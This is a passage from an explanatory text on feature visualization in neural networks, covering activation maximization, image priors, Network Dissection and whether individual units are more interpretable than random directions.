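Activation maximization searches for the x that maximizes p(on | x), while sampling draws images from p(x | on), which also depends on how common each image is. Suppose a complete digit has probability 0.01 and switches the unit on half the time, while an isolated stroke has probability 0.0001 and switches it on 90% of the time. Activation maximization selects the stroke, but sampling produces the digit about 56 times as often as the stroke (0.01 × 0.5 versus 0.0001 × 0.9). The methods give similar results only if p(x | on) is concentrated tightly around one pattern.

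The other method, Lee and colleagues' weighted sum of lower-layer filters, is closely related to gradient ascent. For a second-layer unit with weights v, on top of first-layer sigmoid units with filters W, the gradient is the same weighted sum, except that each filter is also multiplied by the slope of its unit's sigmoid at the current image. If no first-layer unit is on a flat part of its sigmoid, the slopes are fairly similar and the gradient points roughly along the weighted sum. The weighted sum therefore resembles a single step of gradient ascent. Later steps account for how the slopes change with the image.

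In the experiments on digits, Erhan and colleagues combined the 100 most strongly connected filters, a number they admit was subjective. The result seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximization found, and it was less sharp. But they had no objective measure for comparing the three methods, so they judged them by how the pictures looked. Sampling also failed on the 20 by 20 patches, because the samples formed many separate groups and their average was no longer interpretable.

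### Images of a class

Le and colleagues used the same approach on their network trained on YouTube frames, computing the input of length 1 that most activated their best face neuron. They saw a face in the result, as they had in the test images that most activated the neuron. They noted that those images may reflect noise in the test set and that gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so agreement between the two methods is reassuring.

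Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 class labels. With labels, there is no need to hunt for a face neuron, because each output unit stands for a known class. For a class c with score S_c(I) on image I, they maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where λ is a positive constant. The second term, an L2 penalty, replaces the fixed length. Take the linear unit with weights (3, 4). Setting the gradient of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²) to zero gives x = (3, 4)/(2λ). The best input still points in the direction of the weights, and λ determines its length. With λ = 2.5 it is (0.6, 0.8), the same as with a fixed length of 1. The difference is that a penalty lets the length vary from unit to unit. A unit with weights (0.3, 0.4) has a best input only a tenth as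 long for the same λ, so it would get a fainter picture.

Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from every training image, so they started the search from an image of zeros, which represented the average, and added the average back afterwards. Many of the resulting images look unnatural, but they contain recognisable pieces of the class, such as dog faces, fox ears or cup handles, often repeated many times. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that the images are mostly grey because the penalty keeps pixels near the average except where an edge or a colour raises the score.

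Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise the probability. A classifier usually computes probabilities from scores with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. With two classes, an image that scores 10 for "fox" and 8 for "wolf" gets a fox probability of 88%. An image that scores only 6 for "fox" but 0 for "wolf" gets 99.8%. Maximising the probability favours the second image, even though its evidence for a fox is weaker. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the results "were not visually prominent".

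Others maximise the class probability instead. Montavon and colleagues maximise its logarithm, again with an L2 penalty. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason for using the probability in their survey. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" (a kind of antelope) is likely to produce an image that also activates the "impala" unit strongly, perhaps even more strongly, because the two animals look alike. To distinguish the class, an input must also keep the other scores low. The choice therefore depends on whether one wants to know what activates a unit or what distinguishes it from the other class units. This choice matters more than whether to take a unit's value before or after a sigmoid, because the softmax depends on other units and can change which input scores highest.

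Simonyan and colleagues also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet projections are nearly the same as the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, except in how they handle rectifiers. Backpropagation passes a signal back through a rectifier if the rectifier's input was positive on the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. Zeiler and Fergus therefore used something close to a single gradient, computed at a real photograph, whereas activation maximization changes its starting image over many gradient steps.

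### Strong responses to unrecognisable images

Erhan's fixed length and Simonyan's penalty both limit an image's overall contrast, but they don't require the image to be recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran the search without a penalty on AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. They started from the average training image plus a very small amount of noise, and followed the gradient of the softmax probability for 20 example classes until the probability reached 99.99% for each image. Most of the images were unrecognisable.

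Real photographs rarely get such scores. The network's median confidence in its top choice was 60.3% across the 50,000 validation photographs, and 86.7% across those it classified correctly. If the strongest input were a good guide to what a unit detects, it should be at least as recognisable as a typical photograph of the class, but here it was far less recognisable.

Nguyen and colleagues maximised the probability, which Simonyan and colleagues had advised against, but the softmax can't be the only reason their images were hard to recognise. Adding an L2 penalty while still maximising the probability made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. Stronger constraints, including a slight blur at every step, made some images clearer still, but many classes then never reached 99%. The images that people can recognise are therefore not the strongest inputs. Starting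 from different random noise also led to different images, which did not happen in most of Erhan and colleagues' searches.

The effect doesn't depend on gradients either. Nguyen and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those that raise the network's score. When the algorithm changed each pixel separately, the network's median confidence was only 21.6%, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When the algorithm composed images from regular patterns, the median rose to 88.1%. People would not have recognised most of these images either, but many contained a clue to the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, gave the same label to about 64% of such images, so they were not just quirks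 of one network. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a high score requires only features that distinguish a class from the others, and that an image can have those features without the overall shape of the object.

Their leading explanation for the unrecognisable images is that a classifier only learns where to draw boundaries between classes. In a high-dimensional space, the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that real photographs occupy, so an image can lie deep inside the "lion" region but far from every photograph of a lion.

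A linear unit shows why the number of pixels matters. A color image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 input values. Suppose each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and we change every input value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each change adds only 0.0001, but together they raise the activation by about 15.5. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves it by about 0.04, because most contributions cancel. The coordinated change is nearly 400 times as effective, and it looks like noise if the signs of the weights vary irregularly from pixel to pixel. For a patch of 12 by 12 grey pixels, the same calculation gives a factor of only 12, which may be one reason why Erhan and colleagues did not run into the problem. A search of this kind that starts from a photograph instead of noise can produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered picture of a school bus that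 a network labels an ostrich.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) also found a large gap between computed and natural inputs. It used gradient ascent on a network that predicts human brain responses to video. The predicted response of a face-selective area was about four times as strong for the computed input as for a photograph of a face. The comparison used only one photograph and one line drawing, so a search through many faces might have narrowed the gap. According to the paper, the model does not necessarily treat the computed input as a face in any everyday sense.

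Researchers usually respond by adding an image prior. *SALVE* (2025), for example, runs the same gradient ascent on learned features rather than single units, and penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Montavon and colleagues argue that the right strength for a prior depends on its purpose. If the aim is to see what a correctly learned class looks like, the prior must be strong enough to keep the search near real data. But if the aim is to check a network for faults, too strong a prior can hide the inputs on which the network fails.

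## Making computed inputs recognisable

Without constraints, gradient ascent on a large image tends to produce noise. Researchers therefore add an image prior, which keeps the image similar to natural images. The earliest priors only limited brightness and smoothed out fine detail, while some later ones were networks trained to generate realistic images. The results became much easier to recognise, but researchers also found it harder to tell which parts of an image the unit responds to and which parts the prior added.

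### Penalties and operators

The most direct method is to subtract a penalty from the activation. The search then looks for

x* = arg max (a(x) − R(x)),

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is large for images that look unnatural. Simonyan's L2 penalty is the case R(x) = λ‖x‖². Each step follows two gradients, one to raise the activation and one to lower the penalty:

x ← x + ε₁∇a(x) − ε₂∇R(x).

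Yosinski and colleagues used an operator instead of a penalty. An operator r turns an image into a slightly more natural version of itself, and they applied it after every gradient step:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x)).

The operator r has the same effect as an L2 penalty when it multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1. Using an operator is more general than using a penalty, because r can also be a rule that doesn't correspond to the gradient of any penalty, such as setting the faintest pixels to zero.

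Researchers in one study tried four operators to make the computed images more recognisable. Shrinking all the pixel values stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, and blurring removes fine-grained noise. The other two clear the background, which otherwise fills with patterns because almost every pixel can raise the activation a little. One of these sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The other does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimating each contribution as the pixel's value times its gradient.

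Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. The one they considered best blurred the image every four steps, used a tiny amount of shrinking, and set no pixels to zero. They thought a set of these images was nearly always enough to guess the class, but they did not measure this.

### Removing fine-grained noise

Nobody fully understands why the noise is so fine-grained. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively trace it to the first layer, where some filters respond to broad stripes and others to narrow ones. On natural images, the five filters for the broadest stripes had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five narrowest. A second-layer unit that relies equally on both therefore needs weights about 17 times as large for the narrow stripes. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes the narrow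 stripes much more. Another likely cause, according to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is that pooling and filters that move more than one pixel at a time leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Blurring suppresses such noise but also softens real edges. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced for this purpose, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The table compares it with the sum of squared differences for three rows of six pixels. The last column shows the four middle pixels after a blur that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

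| Row | Pixel values | Total variation | Squared differences | Middle pixels after a blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 |
| Gradual change | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

The blur removes the noise but smears the edge. A penalty on squared differences would also favour smearing, since the gradual change scores only 0.2. Total variation gives the sharp edge and the gradual change the same score, so it discourages noise without encouraging blur. But it still penalises an edge more than a flat area, and Olah and colleagues count it among the methods that suppress some legitimate detail.

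Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced random jitter in 2015, in the work at Google that produced DeepDream. The researcher keeps a canvas slightly larger than the network's input, say 272 by 272 pixels for a network that takes 227 by 227, and optimises a randomly placed crop at each step. A pattern survives only if it activates the unit in slightly different positions. If the gradient contains a row of alternating values, +1, −1, +1, −1, shifting it by one pixel reverses every sign, so the changes from the two positions cancel. Stripes with peaks eight pixels apart keep about 92% of their strength when averaged over the same one-pixel shift. Olah and colleagues also rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step.

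Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared these priors on a variant of AlexNet, again judging all the results by eye. Total variation worked as well alone as with jitter. Blurring worked equally well if they added jitter and gradually reduced the blur during the search. Jitter made images crisp but did not fix unnatural colors or repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. To reduce the repetition, they started with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce one blurry object in the middle, and then sharpened mainly the central pixels.

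DeepDream also maximises a different objective, the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer rather than the activation of one unit. The gradient of this sum is 2Σaᵢ∇aᵢ, so each unit's gradient is weighted by its current activation. A unit with an activation of 5 gets five times the weight of a unit with an activation of 1. When the search starts from a photograph, it therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in it. The result gives an impression of what the layer responds to, but it can't show what any one unit does.

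### Searching in Fourier coordinates

Olah and colleagues obtained clearer images by changing the coordinates of the search. They used the Fourier transform to describe an image by the strengths of the waves that add up to it, from broad to fine, instead of by its pixels. In natural images, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so the researchers rescaled the waves to give every frequency the same energy. They also replaced red, green and blue with three color coordinates that are uncorrelated across the training images.

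Suppose an image has one broad wave with strength b and one fine wave with strength f, and a unit's activation is b + f. If we search over b and f, a gradient step changes both by the same amount. Now suppose fine waves are typically a tenth as strong as broad ones, so we write f = z/10 and search over b and z instead. The derivative with respect to z is 0.1, so a step that changes b by 1 changes z by 0.1 and f by only 0.01. The fine wave now changes a hundredth as much as the broad one, although the activation is still b + f.

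In principle, changing the coordinates affects only the route of the search, not the location of the peaks. But if there are many peaks, a different route can lead to a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a prior. Ordinary gradient ascent kept producing better images the longer they ran it, which suggests it was just slow. But with all other constraints switched off, the new coordinates seemed to reduce the noise. For most of their images, they ran 2,560 steps in these coordinates with random shifts, rotations and rescaling.

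### Searching the codes of an image generator

The priors described so far contain no information about objects. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a second network, a generator, that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It was trained on the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, in response to ImageNet photographs. From these activations, the generator was trained to produce an image that resembled the original photograph, that caused similar activations in CaffeNet, and that a third network could not distinguish from a real photograph.

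To visualize a unit, the search changes the code and leaves the weights of both networks frozen.

1. Choose a starting code h.
2. Run the generator to get an image, G(h).
3. Feed the image to the network under study and read the unit's activation, a(G(h)).
4. Pass the gradient back through that network to the image, and then through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code to raise the activation, and shrink it slightly.
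6. Clip each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs.
7. Repeat from the second step.

Apart from the clipping, the update is

h ← h + ε₁∂a(G(h))/∂h − ε₂∂R(h)/∂h,

where R penalises long codes. The search now has 4,096 numbers to adjust instead of 154,587 pixel values, and changing one of them alters many pixels together, in ways the generator has learned from photographs.

The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones. In the scene network that Zhou and colleagues had studied, the images showed that a unit that responded to television screens also responded to people on the screen. The sequences computed for a video-classifying network had frames in no sensible order. Nguyen and colleagues then shuffled the frames of real videos and found that this hardly changed the network's decisions.

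The method worked well on a network with the same design as CaffeNet that was trained on scenes, but the images got worse the more a network's design differed from CaffeNet's. This makes networks hard to compare, because a poor image may result from a mismatch with the generator rather than from what the unit has learned. The generator also produced poor images of faces.

### Sampling from a prior times a classifier

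All these methods fit into one probabilistic framework, which *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) proposed and Nguyen and colleagues explain in their 2019 survey. Let p(x) be the probability of an image and p(y | x) the probability that the network assigns to unit y given that image. Their product is the joint probability p(x, y) = p(x)p(y | x). A sampler can draw images in proportion to this product by repeating the step

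x ← x + ε₁∇log p(y | x) + ε₂∇log p(x) + noise.

The first gradient makes the unit more active relative to the others in its layer. The second makes the image more likely, and the noise keeps the search from settling on a single image. Each method corresponds to a choice of these terms:

| Method | Term that makes images more likely | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | None, so all images count as equally likely | No |
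| L2 penalty | Shrinks the image towards the average image | No |
| Blur, total variation, jitter | Simple hand-made rules | No |
| Generator | Shrinks and clips the code | No |
| *Plug & Play Generative Networks* | Learned prior over codes | Yes |

For example, if p(x) is a bell curve centred on the average image, then ∇log p(x) points straight towards that image, so it pulls x in the same direction as the L2 penalty.

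The framework suggests another reason why Simonyan and colleagues got poor images when they maximised a class's probability. The gradient of a softmax probability contains the probability as a factor. When 1,000 classes are about equally probable, this factor is about 0.001, so the search barely changes the image at first. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor, and maximising the logarithm worked well.

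Adding a prior can change which feature the search finds. In the earlier example of the digit and the stroke, the stroke activates the unit most, and the search finds it when there is no prior. With a prior, the search finds the digit, which looks better but activates the unit less. This happens even if we weaken the prior by raising p(x) to a power, as long as the power is above about 0.13.

### Several facets of one unit

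A unit for "bell pepper" has to respond to red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open, but the search usually returns one image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues looked for these different facets by starting the search from different images. For each class, they recorded a late layer's activations on the roughly 1,300 training images, reduced these activations to two dimensions, and split the images into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and ran activation maximization from each average. For hidden units, they replaced the training images with the 1,000 validation images that most activated the unit.

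The ten starts for "bell pepper" produced peppers of different colors, alone and in groups. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building. The images' colors were more natural than before, perhaps because an average image already has a plausible color layout. But some facets were missing. Starting from stuffed peppers produced a whole pepper, either because stuffing has little effect on the unit's activation or because whole peppers are so common that the search tends toward them.

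The search produced stranger images for units in the fully connected layers just before the output. For one unit, it produced something like a turtle wearing goggles, whatever image it started from. The images that strongly activated this unit included turtles, scuba divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. For another unit, the search produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, even from starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck.

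Nguyen and colleagues considered several explanations. The turtle unit might represent something abstract, such as "something underwater", or respond to a round outline that resembles goggles. It might also respond to several unrelated things, or be one part of a distributed code. The researchers tried Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet and another method for highlighting the pixels that activated the unit, but neither showed which explanation was right. Theorists later took up the separate question of why a unit might respond to unrelated things.

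Olah and colleagues computed several images at once and added a penalty to the objective for similarity between them, instead of choosing the starting points. To measure similarity, they summarised each image's texture by multiplying the activations of every pair of channels in a layer and adding the products over all positions, then compared the summaries. For one unit, ordinary activation maximization gave an image like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur texture. The dataset examples that most activated the unit supported this, and included a spoon with a furlike colour and texture. But the penalty can also add irrelevant details, including eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

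Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), gave the trade-off between activation and variety a more exact form. For a batch of images x₁, …, xₙ, they maximised

Σa(xᵢ) + αΣlog P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where P is the probability under a model of natural images and d is the difference between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. They used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the unit's maximum, a threshold they chose by looking at the images.

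The last term is the smallest distance between any two images, rather than the average, because the average can be just as large when some images are duplicates. For example, a complex cell responds to stripes in any position, which can be described by an angle from 0° to 360°. Six images spaced evenly, 60° apart, cover the whole range of positions, while three at 0° and three at 180° cover only two positions. The average angle between pairs is 108° in both cases, but the smallest is 60° in the first and 0° in the second.

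They tested the method on a simulated complex cell that responded slightly more to one position than to others. Without the last term, four of six random starts ended at the single best position, although the cell's response was at least 80% as strong everywhere else. Adding the term spread the images evenly. In one fairly early layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, they could at least double the smallest distance between images for every unit while losing no more than 10% of the activation, and for some units they could increase that distance 100-fold. Units in a copy of the network with random weights had much less of this flexibility, so training must have produced it.

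Some units responded to a texture in any position, while others responded to a shape only in a particular place, even if it was slightly distorted. ResNet-50, a classifier with a different design, had far fewer texture units in its early layers. A single maximising image per unit would not have revealed this difference. Cadena and colleagues also warn against maximising a whole channel, as Olah and colleagues usually did, because a pattern that works in every position can hide the particular arrangement each unit responds to. For one unit, the whole-channel image resembled a field of slanted edges, although the unit itself responded most to a circle with rays.

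### Does the content come from the unit or the prior?

Stronger priors make it harder to tell which features of an image the unit detects. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to dataset search. Images near the unconstrained end contain a lot of noise, while those near the dataset end are realistic but can include things that merely tend to occur with what the unit detects.

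A strong prior can also exclude the inputs that most activate a unit. Suppose a generator can only draw two-pixel images whose pixels are equal, and a unit has weights (3, −4), so it responds to a difference between the pixels. The unit's best input of length 1 is (0.6, −0.8), with an activation of 5. The generator's best image of that length is (−0.71, −0.71), with an activation of 0.71. A researcher who saw only this image would conclude that the unit detects uniform darkness. The low activation is a clue that something is wrong, so it is worth reporting activations along with the images. Judging images by their appearance won't help, since Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how recognisable their generator's images were and how strongly they activated a unit. They also chose the settings that gave the highest-quality images.

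They did test the objection, however, by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 made from altered images. To alter the images, they cut each one into quarters and rearranged them at random for one network, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. Then they visualized the output units with the same generator as before. Units for ordinary classes often gave whole, sharp objects in realistic colors, whereas units for altered classes gave cut-up, wrongly colored or blurry ones. The generator therefore could not have been imposing wholeness, realistic color and sharpness on every unit, even though it had learned from ordinary photographs.

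For some classes, the method produced patches of texture instead of a whole object. Only 2% of the training images for "school bus", for example, showed a typical view of the whole bus, compared with 31% for "table lamp". Nguyen and colleagues also moved the typical views from five such classes into separate new classes and trained a network on the regrouped images. The images computed for the new classes then showed whole objects, including a complete bus with wheels and windows.

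I find these experiments convincing about general properties of the images, but they leave particular details open.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the computed image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator was trained on photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might include grass even if grass has no effect on the unit. Removing the grass from the image and measuring the activation again would show whether the unit responds to it.

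Nguyen and colleagues describe a check of this kind in their survey. They computed images that made a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds, which suggested that the network didn't need a bird to produce the caption. They confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, after which the network still reported a bird.

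The choice of prior also affects the evidence on whether classifiers learn the overall shape of objects. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their unrecognisable images of 2014 that classifiers learn a few distinctive features of a class and ignore overall shape. Yosinski and colleagues replied that the priors may have been too weak. Their images included beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. Blurring and shrinking contain no information about beetles, so that structure must have come from the classifier. The images are therefore stronger evidence of what the classifier has learned than a realistic picture from a generator trained on many photographs of animals. They show that the classifier has learned something about overall shape, but not that it needs the shape to recognise a beetle.

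### Living neurons and newer networks

Neuroscientists have used the same techniques to find images that excite living neurons. They can't compute a neuron's gradient, so they either train a network to predict the neuron's responses and run gradient ascent on that network, or adjust a generator's input code according to the firing they record. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a predictive network for neurons in area V4 of the monkey visual cortex, and Walker and colleagues used one for the primary visual cortex of mice. Ponce and colleagues used a generator and recorded firing in the monkey inferotemporal cortex. All three groups reported that computed images drove neurons more strongly than the natural images they used for comparison. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, some of the images from macaque experiments resembled monkeys, or nurses the animal often met, and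 others showed eyes for neurons already known to respond to faces. These experiments avoid one weakness of purely artificial studies because they test the computed image on the actual neuron, but they can't show that no better image exists.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied activation maximization to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. They treated one position in that list as a channel and combined its activations over all patches. They searched in Fourier coordinates for 1,000 steps per image, with random shifts, rotations and rescaling. They compared the transformer ViT-B/16 with three convolutional networks.

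All four networks produced red and black spots for the "ladybug" output unit, but the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Images for the transformer's first layers contained fine dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were more complex and extended across the image. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuseness to the way transformers combine information from distant patches, but they did not test this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues had warned in their survey that different network designs often need different search settings, so some of the difference between the images may come from those settings.

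Zhu and Cangelosi also describe Magnitude Constrained Optimization, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each wave at its value in natural images and searches only over the waves' positions. This gives the image a natural balance of broad and fine detail without a generator that has learned what objects look like. Researchers have also applied gradient ascent to models other than image classifiers, as in the 2026 work on TRIBE v2, the model of human brain responses.

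## Comparing single units with combinations of units

The searches described so far look for the input that most activates one unit at a time, but they would work just as well for any other direction in a layer. Searching unit by unit makes sense only if units are at least as easy to interpret as other directions. A 2013 test found no difference in interpretability between them. Later tests, which scored units against labelled images, did find a difference, but they also found that most concepts involve several units.

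### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the top images for single units with the top images for random directions. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations on image x, and let I be a set of images that the network did not see in training. The top image for unit i is

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For a random direction v, the formula is the same with v in place of eᵢ. For example, if a layer's three units have activations 2, 0 and 5, then e₃ = (0, 0, 1) gives 5, while v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2.

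"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most activate single units with those that most activate random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. In both a convolutional network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and AlexNet, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. In the digit network, the paper described one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. It concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units, which is close to what Smolensky had argued in the 1980s.

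Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye, without a score, and a description containing "or" makes it easy to find a theme after seeing the images. But even if units were special, ranking would produce similar-looking images for most directions. For example, in a layer with two units, pictures of dogs might give activations of about (10, 2) and pictures of cars about (3, 9). The direction (0.8, 0.6) scores dogs at about 9.2 and cars at about 7.8, so dogs fill the top of its list. The direction (0.6, 0.8) scores dogs at about 7.6 and cars at about 9, so cars fill the top of its list. Both lists look coherent because similar images have similar activations, and the group furthest along a direction is ranked first.

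### Scoring units against labelled images

A fairer comparison has to include more than the inputs that activate a unit most. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each channel of a convolutional network by how well it marks out a labelled concept across a whole dataset. They combined five existing datasets into Broden, in which people or programs had labelled images with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colors. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

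For each unit, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
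5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 600, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union has 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25. The score falls if the unit misses lamps or responds to other things.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit's active pixels and a concept's pixels each numbered 500, an overlap of just 39 would be enough. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. A unit with a low IoU can also be a fairly useful detector, because IoU penalises imprecise outlines. Bau, Zhu and colleagues later studied a scene classifier in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) and found a unit with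 an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. Its peak activation still separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Paid online workers checked the labels. They saw 15 of a unit's top image regions and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

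### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used this score to test the 2013 result. If most directions in a layer are interpretable, replacing the units with random directions should leave the number of detectors roughly unchanged. If training aligns concepts with individual units, the number should fall.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, replacing the units with 256 new directions at right angles to each other. With only two units, a and b, a rotation by 45° would give (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. With 256 units, each new direction mixes all of them, typically with weights of magnitude around 1/16. After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations caused a smaller drop.

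The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by applying the reverse rotation to its own weights. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed that a network can learn to do this. An AlexNet reached 51.9% accuracy when they retrained its upper layers on the original activations and 51.7% when they retrained them on the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

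Random directions have coherent top images but are poor detectors. In the example with dogs and cars, suppose there are 100 images of each kind and each score varies evenly by up to 1 either way. The first unit gives dogs between 9 and 11 and cars between 2 and 4, so its 100 strongest images are exactly the dogs. The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives dogs between 8.2 and 10.2 and cars between 6.8 and 8.8. Its top 70 images are all dogs, so a page of the top 16 would show only dogs. But its top 100 contain about 85 dogs and 15 cars, so its IoU for dogs is 85/115, or about 0.74, compared with 1 for the first unit. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose top images all seemed to show heads, but whose IoU for heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

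The rotation test is therefore evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim that units are no better than random directions, but a well-chosen combination of units could still be better than any single unit.

### Why units differ from other directions

The likely reason is the activation function. A rectifier acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from all other directions in the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, and says they make concepts more likely to line up with units but don't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation with new activation functions that favour other axes. The activations then clustered around those axes instead of the unit axes.

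*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) showed that the unit axes also matter for a network's accuracy. Brown and colleagues rotated a layer at random, froze it and retrained all the later layers, then did the same for each layer in turn. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. This seems to contradict the retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but they rotated the activations after the rectifier rather than before it. A rectifier discards negative values, so a rotation before it changes which information the network loses, and later layers can't recover the lost information.

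Bau and colleagues also found that a network trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, was slightly more accurate but had far fewer detectors than one trained without it. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but they did not test this.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same units?

If the task determined what each unit detects, networks trained from different random starts should learn the same units, though in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNet-like networks on ImageNet, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They correlated each unit's activations on the validation images with those of every unit in the same layer of another network.

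Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart. But in the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A unit without a match may detect something that the other network never learned, or the other network may spread the same information over several units. To find out, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, predicting a unit fairly well took about five units in the first layer and two or three in the second. They concluded that these layers mix a local code with a slightly distributed one. A fully distributed code would have required most of the layer for each prediction. In the third to fifth layers, where researchers have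 found most of the object detectors, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

Brown and colleagues later tested whether wider networks have more similar units. They paired the units of two networks to maximize the total correlation, and the average correlation hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Training therefore seems to give each network its own set of axes, one of many that would work. A unit can be part of how one network operates even if not every network has to learn it.

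### Concepts that need several units

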